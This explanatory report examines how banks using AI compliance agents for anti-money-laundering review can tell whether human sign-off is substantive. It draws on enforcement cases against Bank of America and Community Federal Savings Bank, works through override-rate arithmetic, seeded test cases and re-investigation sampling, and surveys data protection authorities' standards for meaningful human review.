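Managers at both banks dealt with the shortage of reviewers by capping the number of alerts, so reviewers could still work carefully on the ones they received. A bank whose compliance agent can investigate any number of alerts has less reason to cap them, but if it still requires a person's approval, the same shortage will reduce the time each person spends on a review. An examiner would find this harder to detect than a cap, because a cap is a setting in the monitoring software, while a hurried approval looks like any other completed review.

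### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

Staffing also shaped what investigators saw at Bank of America. The bank's penalties total more than $1.21 billion, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America*. FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion of that on 13 October 2026 and, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*, credited the OCC's $750 million against it. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits to the facts and violations, which ran from January 2018 to July 2025. It admits to willfulness only in the civil sense, which covers reckless disregard and doesn't require a bad motive.

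Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) describes how the bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, decided what a person would see:

1. The system gave each alert a score and grouped the alerts by customer.
2. It opened a case only if the group reached 20 points within 13 months.
3. If the group stayed below 20, the alerts generally did not go to an investigator.

Bank of America based the threshold on "stakeholder judgment" and kept it until December 2023. Some high-risk factors counted for only one point. When the bank tested groups that had scored just under 20, between 38% and 45% of them led to a SAR. In the 2018 industry survey, banks filed SARs on 42% of the cases they investigated, so the customers Bank of America was leaving out were about as suspicious as the ones other banks investigated.

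The bank's own tests had repeatedly shown the problem, but its 2021 changes to the scoring lowered the weights overall, and staff described the purpose as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. In 2023 the global head of financial crimes had a senior manager redo a test that had produced an unwelcome result, and the conclusion of the second version was that the system was "working as intended". After the bank lowered the threshold, a review of past activity found nearly 8,900 missed SARs, involving almost $4 billion.

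The bank expected that changing the threshold would double its investigations and require about 750 more people. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the increase at roughly 16,000 investigations a month, which is about 21 per additional person, or one every working day. The 750 may include managers and support staff, but the figure suggests that investigators at a large bank complete far fewer serious investigations than the 28 or 60 a day in the table, which would suit only simpler cases.

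Accounts of the OCC's order also describe a shortage of investigators later in the process. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that 200,000 alerts had no assigned investigator in 2024, and that from 2019 to 2023, 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured never went to investigation. A roundup published the same day by their own firm, Lowenstein Sandler, instead describes those percentages as the share of potentially suspicious activity on which the bank filed no SARs. It attributes the missing filings partly to the software and partly to a lack of investigators for open cases. On the first reading, no person saw any of this activity, while on the second, some of it had already become a case and was waiting for an investigator.

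Staff skills were another weakness, which hiring 750 people alone would not have fixed. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news report based on the OCC's announcement, says the bank hadn't properly trained key employees to identify, investigate and report suspicious activity.

Crowley and Priamursky describe another fault, in which automation can spread a human error. When an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, the bank's system would automatically release later payments that matched the same criteria. If an analyst wrongly cleared one payment to the oven installer, the software could repeat her mistake on every similar payment without human review. An agent that learns from analysts' past decisions could do the same on a larger scale.

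These accounts support only the claim that a bank under pressure may decide how much suspicious activity to review based on how many staff it has. They contain no claim that investigators rushed the cases they received. Crowley and Priamursky describe Bank of America's systems as following fixed rules and say it is unclear whether the bank used AI.

### A small bank whose software closed too much

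The enforcement case most similar to the use of a compliance agent involves a much smaller bank, Community Federal Savings Bank. On 21 May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against it over its anti-money-laundering programme and suspicious activity reporting. The bank used an automated system to sort its alerts. Willkie (2026) quotes the finding that the system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that should have gone to staff for further review.

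The order bears on KPMG's claim that regulators won't accept a machine as the final actor on a case, but it isn't a ruling on AI, because a system that sorts alerts may be much simpler than an agent. According to Willkie, the criticism was that some of the closed alerts needed a person's attention, which doesn't mean every alert does. But a bank whose agent closes nine alerts in ten should expect an examiner to ask about that percentage first.

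### What tired people miss without an agent

Human review without AI agents is a poor standard. An investigator who has spent 45 minutes copying figures between systems may have little energy left for the 15 minutes of work that matter. TD Bank's reviewers repeatedly dismissed correct sanctions alerts on the same woman for four years, without advice from a language model. No one reviewed Bank of America's 200,000 unassigned alerts.

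At an hour per alert, one investigator would need about 130 years to clear a backlog of that size. If an agent gathered the records and the investigator spent 15 minutes on each alert, it would take 32 years of work, which a team of 32 could finish in one year. At seven minutes per alert, it would take 15 years of work. Many of the alerts probably needed less than an hour, but review with the agent would still be faster. A hurried review of the caterer's deposits is better than leaving them in a queue for a year, provided that the bank treats the faster pace as temporary.

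Better tools can also lead people to take more care. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to decide how to manage difficult cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using only their normal resources and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

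This result is compatible with the Pakistani trial. Goh and colleagues compared a working model with no model, while Qazi and colleagues compared good advice with deliberately flawed advice. Language models can improve decisions on average and still lead people into error when the model is wrong. For banks, the extra two minutes may be the more useful finding, because the doctors had no quota and chose to spend the time thinking.

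A bank could make the same choice. If an agent does take over the gathering, an investigator with 30 minutes for each case would finish 14 a day, twice as many as before, and have twice as long to decide about each customer. She could use some of that time to phone the caterer's branch.

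## What can override rates show about whether sign-off is substantive?

An investigator with 30 minutes for each case can still approve whatever the agent recommends. To check whether she really reviewed the case, most managers would start with the override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A rate of 2% might mean that the agent is very good or that reviewers approve its recommendations without checking them.

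### Two banks with the same override rate

The rate depends on the agent's error rate (e), the share of its errors that reviewers catch (d), and the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly overturn (f):

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The first term covers justified overrides, and the second covers mistaken ones. Suppose two banks each review 1,000 cases and f is 1% at both.

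| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate (e) | 1% | 10% |
| Share of errors reviewers catch (d) | 90% | 10% |
| Errors the agent makes | 10 | 100 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 9 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations they overturn | 9.9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 1.89% | 1.90% |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 90 |

Bank B lets through 90 times as many errors as the other bank, but their override rates wouldn't reveal the difference. Checking override accuracy, which the software vendor Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* lists among its tests of real review, wouldn't help much either, because about half of the overrides are right at each bank. Bank B's extra errors are in the cases that its reviewers approved.

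The override rate is more useful if the bank has measured the agent's error rate separately. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than they overrode decisions, so the share of errors they catch (d) can't be higher than the override rate divided by the agent's error rate (e). At Bank B that limit is 19%, so reviewers catch fewer than one error in five even if every override was right. At Bank A the same calculation gives 189%, which doesn't narrow the range of possible values for d.

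*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. This is true only if the person has handled enough cases. If an agent gets one recommendation in 200 wrong, there is a 61% chance that 100 cases will contain no errors for a reviewer to override. Over 1,000 cases, that chance is below 1%.

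### Planting errors in the queue

A bank can measure d directly with seeded cases, which contain a known error and go into the reviewer's queue without her knowledge. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, calls this mystery shopping. It also suggests regularly giving staff a case to decide without the algorithm.

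The bank needs a fair number of seeded cases to show that a reviewer's miss rate is low. If she misses a share m of errors, her chance of catching all n seeded cases is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. So if she catches all n, the bank can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 5% for 60 cases and about 30% for ten. If she misses one of the 60, the limit rises to about 8%.

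For a reviewer who handles 28 cases a day, 60 seeded cases would be about 1% of a year's work. They would also give her practice at spotting errors, which she rarely gets with an accurate agent. The bank can't spread the 60 cases over ten reviewers and treat the team's score as each reviewer's, because the team would still score 90% if nine reviewers caught every error and the tenth approved everything.

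The result also depends on which errors the bank plants. If it changes the caterer's wire from $26,000 to $62,000, it learns only whether reviewers compare numbers. A harder test would be a summary that attributes her February deposits to wedding-season trade, or one that leaves out the six other customers who pay her Turkish supplier. Cases that investigators have already settled are a good source of such tests.

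Staff have to remove seeded cases before decisions on them take effect, because a reviewer's mistake could otherwise freeze a real customer's account. The bank also needs to keep changing the cases and keep them secret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the same advice for software tests, since anyone who learns what is in a test can prepare for it.

### Investigating approved cases again

Seeded cases measure how well reviewers catch planted errors. The bank can estimate how many real errors got through by having investigators redo a random sample of approved cases from scratch, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

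At Bank B, about 9% of the approved recommendations are wrong. An investigator who redid 50 of those cases and recognised every error would have a 99% chance of finding at least one, and would find four or five on average. In 50 cases from Bank A, she would probably find none. The results would therefore distinguish the two banks, which the override rate could not do. At an hour per case, each review would take about 50 hours.

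A bank could adapt the design of *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI. Raters aren't told which system produced each case or how an automated judge scored it. The researchers divide the cases into groups, sample from each group, and weight each result by the number of cases it represents. Some items go to a senior reviewer, along with a random 10% of the rest.

The weighting matters if a bank rechecks risky cases more often. Suppose it approved 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk closures, and investigators redo 30 of each. They find one error among the low-risk cases and six among the high-risk ones. The unweighted error rate is 7 in 60, or about 12%. But each low-risk case in the sample represents 30 closures and each high-risk case about 3.3, so the weighted estimate is 30 low-risk errors and 20 high-risk errors in 1,000 closures, or 5%.

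Two competent investigators can reach different conclusions about the caterer, so a disagreement isn't always an error. In the clinical study, all ten annotators rated the same 50 cases so that the researchers could measure how often the annotators agreed. A bank should first measure agreement among its own investigators in a similar way. If they disagree with one another on 10% of cases, a 9% disagreement with the original reviewers doesn't show that the reviewers did badly.

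A bank also needs separate figures for its software and its staff, as *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates. This simulation of American food benefits assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of those, so 64% get fixed. If either rate drops to 60%, 48% get fixed, so the total alone doesn't show whether the software or the staff did worse.

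When staff reviewed only what the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors after either drop, compared with 21 if either figure was 100%. When staff also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 or 25 jurisdictions met the target after one of the drops. These results depend on assumed rates, but they support checking some of the cases an agent classifies as harmless.

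### Time, records opened and later outcomes

A bank's systems already log how long a reviewer had a file open and which records she looked at. These logs are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A reviewer who approves a 20-page file in 15 seconds hasn't read it, but one who had it open for 15 minutes may have been doing something else.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much it matters which records a reviewer opens, using an AI model to check financial drafts. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another company or an earlier period. With one lookup, the model caught 32% of the wrong figures, compared with 15% for a random lookup. With nine lookups, it caught them all. Every error the model missed was in a line it hadn't checked.

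People may open the right record and still miss the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed hidden defects but felt confident. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An investigator who opens the same five records in every case could make the same mistake, and a ticked box confirming that she reviewed the file wouldn't show whether she had.

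Comparing reviewers helps if the bank assigns cases at random. With an expected override rate of 2%, a reviewer who handles 500 cases would usually make between 4 and 16 overrides by chance alone. Her manager should look into a total of zero or 40, though a total of 40 may mean that she reads the files and her colleagues don't. Rates can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their earlier habits, so a bank shouldn't rely on figures from an agent's first few months.

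Later events provide some evidence too. The decision to close an alert looks worse if the same customer is the subject of a SAR six months later, and a customer's complaint may show that the bank was wrong to close her account. But this evidence arrives slowly, and if a reviewer wrongly closes an alert on a launderer, he may never come to the bank's attention again.

### What an override log should contain

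According to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, many organisations can show that someone overrode a recommendation, but far fewer can reconstruct what that person saw at the time. A useful log would cover approvals as well as overrides, since all 90 errors at Bank B are among its approvals. In the United States, much of this logging would be voluntary, because FinCEN doesn't require banks to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report.

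An entry for the caterer's alert might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the bank can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Closing an alert | Separate rates for alerts, sanctions matches and exits |
| Agent version | Model and instructions in use on 3 March | Whether errors rose after an update |
| Recommendation and confidence | Close, 94% | Whether reviewers catch confident mistakes |
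| Material shown | Summary and 12 linked records | Whether she could have found the error |
| Her first view | Escalate, no invoice | Whether the agent changed her mind |
| Records opened and time | Deposits and payee history, 14 minutes | Whether she checked the relevant evidence |
| Final disposition | Escalated | Whether she overrode the agent |
| Reason | "The deposits were in February, before the wedding season." | Which fault to fix |
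| Who settled the disagreement | Team leader | Whether managers reverse her overrides |
| Later outcome | SAR filed on 20 March | Some evidence that she was right |
| Seeded case | No (hidden from her) | Real results separate from test results |

A reviewer's first view is useful only if she records it before she sees the recommendation. The bank also has to decide what counts as an override. If correcting a misspelled name counts the same as reversing a disposition, a reviewer who mostly fixes typing errors will appear to challenge the agent often. Since the log would reveal which customers the bank has reported, only staff permitted to know about SARs should be able to read it.

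### How staff could meet a target for overrides

Suppose managers decide that a healthy override rate is at least 2%. A reviewer can meet that target by overturning 2% of cases at random without opening any of them. Then d and f are both 2%, and the formula gives an override rate of 2% however accurate the agent is. With Bank B's agent, she would catch two of every 100 errors. She could also meet the target by escalating harmless alerts that nobody will question, which would waste her colleagues' time.

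A maximum override rate could be just as harmful. Managers might set one because a vendor promised that staff would accept 98% of its agent's recommendations. A reviewer who disagreed could then return the file to the agent until it changed its answer and approve the new version, so the log would show no override.

Staff may also avoid overrides even when they have no target to meet. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes public employment offices in Poland, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm. A trainer had warned them not to correct its profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

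The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm, and a detailed log could have that effect at a bank. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm anyone's career, even where the employer measures throughput. A bank could use override rates to choose which cases to investigate again, but leave the rates out of appraisals and bonuses.

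### The figures that are public

Starling, Amalgamated, FIS and Genpact have advertised figures for speed and time saved, but none of these is an override rate. The closest figures from the enforcement and court cases described earlier aren't override rates either.

The office of HSBC's nominated officer held back about 55% of the internal reports it received. That would be very high for an override rate, but it measures disagreement between people, and many of the reports were probably tentative.

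Bank of America came closer to re-investigating closed cases when it tested alert groups just below its threshold, about four in ten of which led to a SAR. But the software had screened out those groups, so the result doesn't measure how well people review an agent's recommendations.

Researchers haven't filled this gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) concludes that most work on the subject is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied primarily on people to evaluate their output.

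A bank that did publish an override rate would also need to publish the share of seeded errors its reviewers catch and the error rate among approved cases that investigators have redone. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the bank resembled Bank A or Bank B.

### What data protection authorities accept as meaningful review

Data protection law is concerned with decisions that significantly affect people, so data protection authorities' tests for human review apply more clearly to account closures than to closed alerts. The authorities treat frequent agreement with the software as a reason to examine the review more closely. In 2019 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The law might treat their decisions as solely automated, according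 to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A reviewer who agrees with a very accurate agent 99% of the time could still pass this test if she can show that she genuinely assessed its output.

Reviewers should also consider all available input data and any additional factors, according to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, which summarises ICO and EU guidance. An investigator who reads only the agent's summary would struggle to meet that standard. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, a personal blog post from 2026, adds that the ICO's guidance calls for manageable caseloads, logs of overrides and the reasons for them, and reports to senior management.

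The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 requires a reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains. The draft also gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that may be significant for some people but not others. The ICO encourages organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

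An average override rate can hide differences in the quality of review within one process. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, contrasts a successful candidate, whose answers a hiring manager weighs, with one a manager rejects with a click because of a low automated score. A bank's managers might similarly debate whether to drop a lucrative client, but approve dropping a less lucrative one, such as a caterer, with a click.

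In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority asked the tax administration about the more than 100 tools it uses to select cases for extra attention. The tax administration said that people intervened for over three-quarters of the tools. The authority replied in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) that the tax administration still had to assess whether that intervention was meaningful. Discussing how staff had chosen the selection criteria, it added that an organisation can't demonstrate what it hasn't recorded. A bank that says a person approves every exit should expect similar questions. The authority's final guidance of July 2025 includes override rates among the metrics to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

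The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions and not banks, has a more demanding definition. EDPS (2025) calls oversight meaningful if reviewers are actively involved and their involvement improves the quality of the decisions. Neither invented bank does well by this standard if every wrong decision counts equally. Bank A's reviewers correct 9 errors but introduce 9.9 new ones, leaving it with 10.9 wrong decisions instead of 10. Bank B's reviewers reduce its wrong decisions only from 100 to 99.

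Bank A could reply that a wrongly reopened alert takes an hour of work, whereas a wrongly closed one may let a launderer continue. That is a good defence for alerts but a weaker one for account closures, where either mistake can be serious. If both kinds of mistake count equally, review improves decisions only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, that is, when e × d > (1 − e) × f. Bank A's reviewers would therefore have to overturn fewer than about 0.9% of correct recommendations. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5% and they still caught 90% of its errors, the limit would be about 0.45%, so a more accurate agent makes the condition harder to meet.
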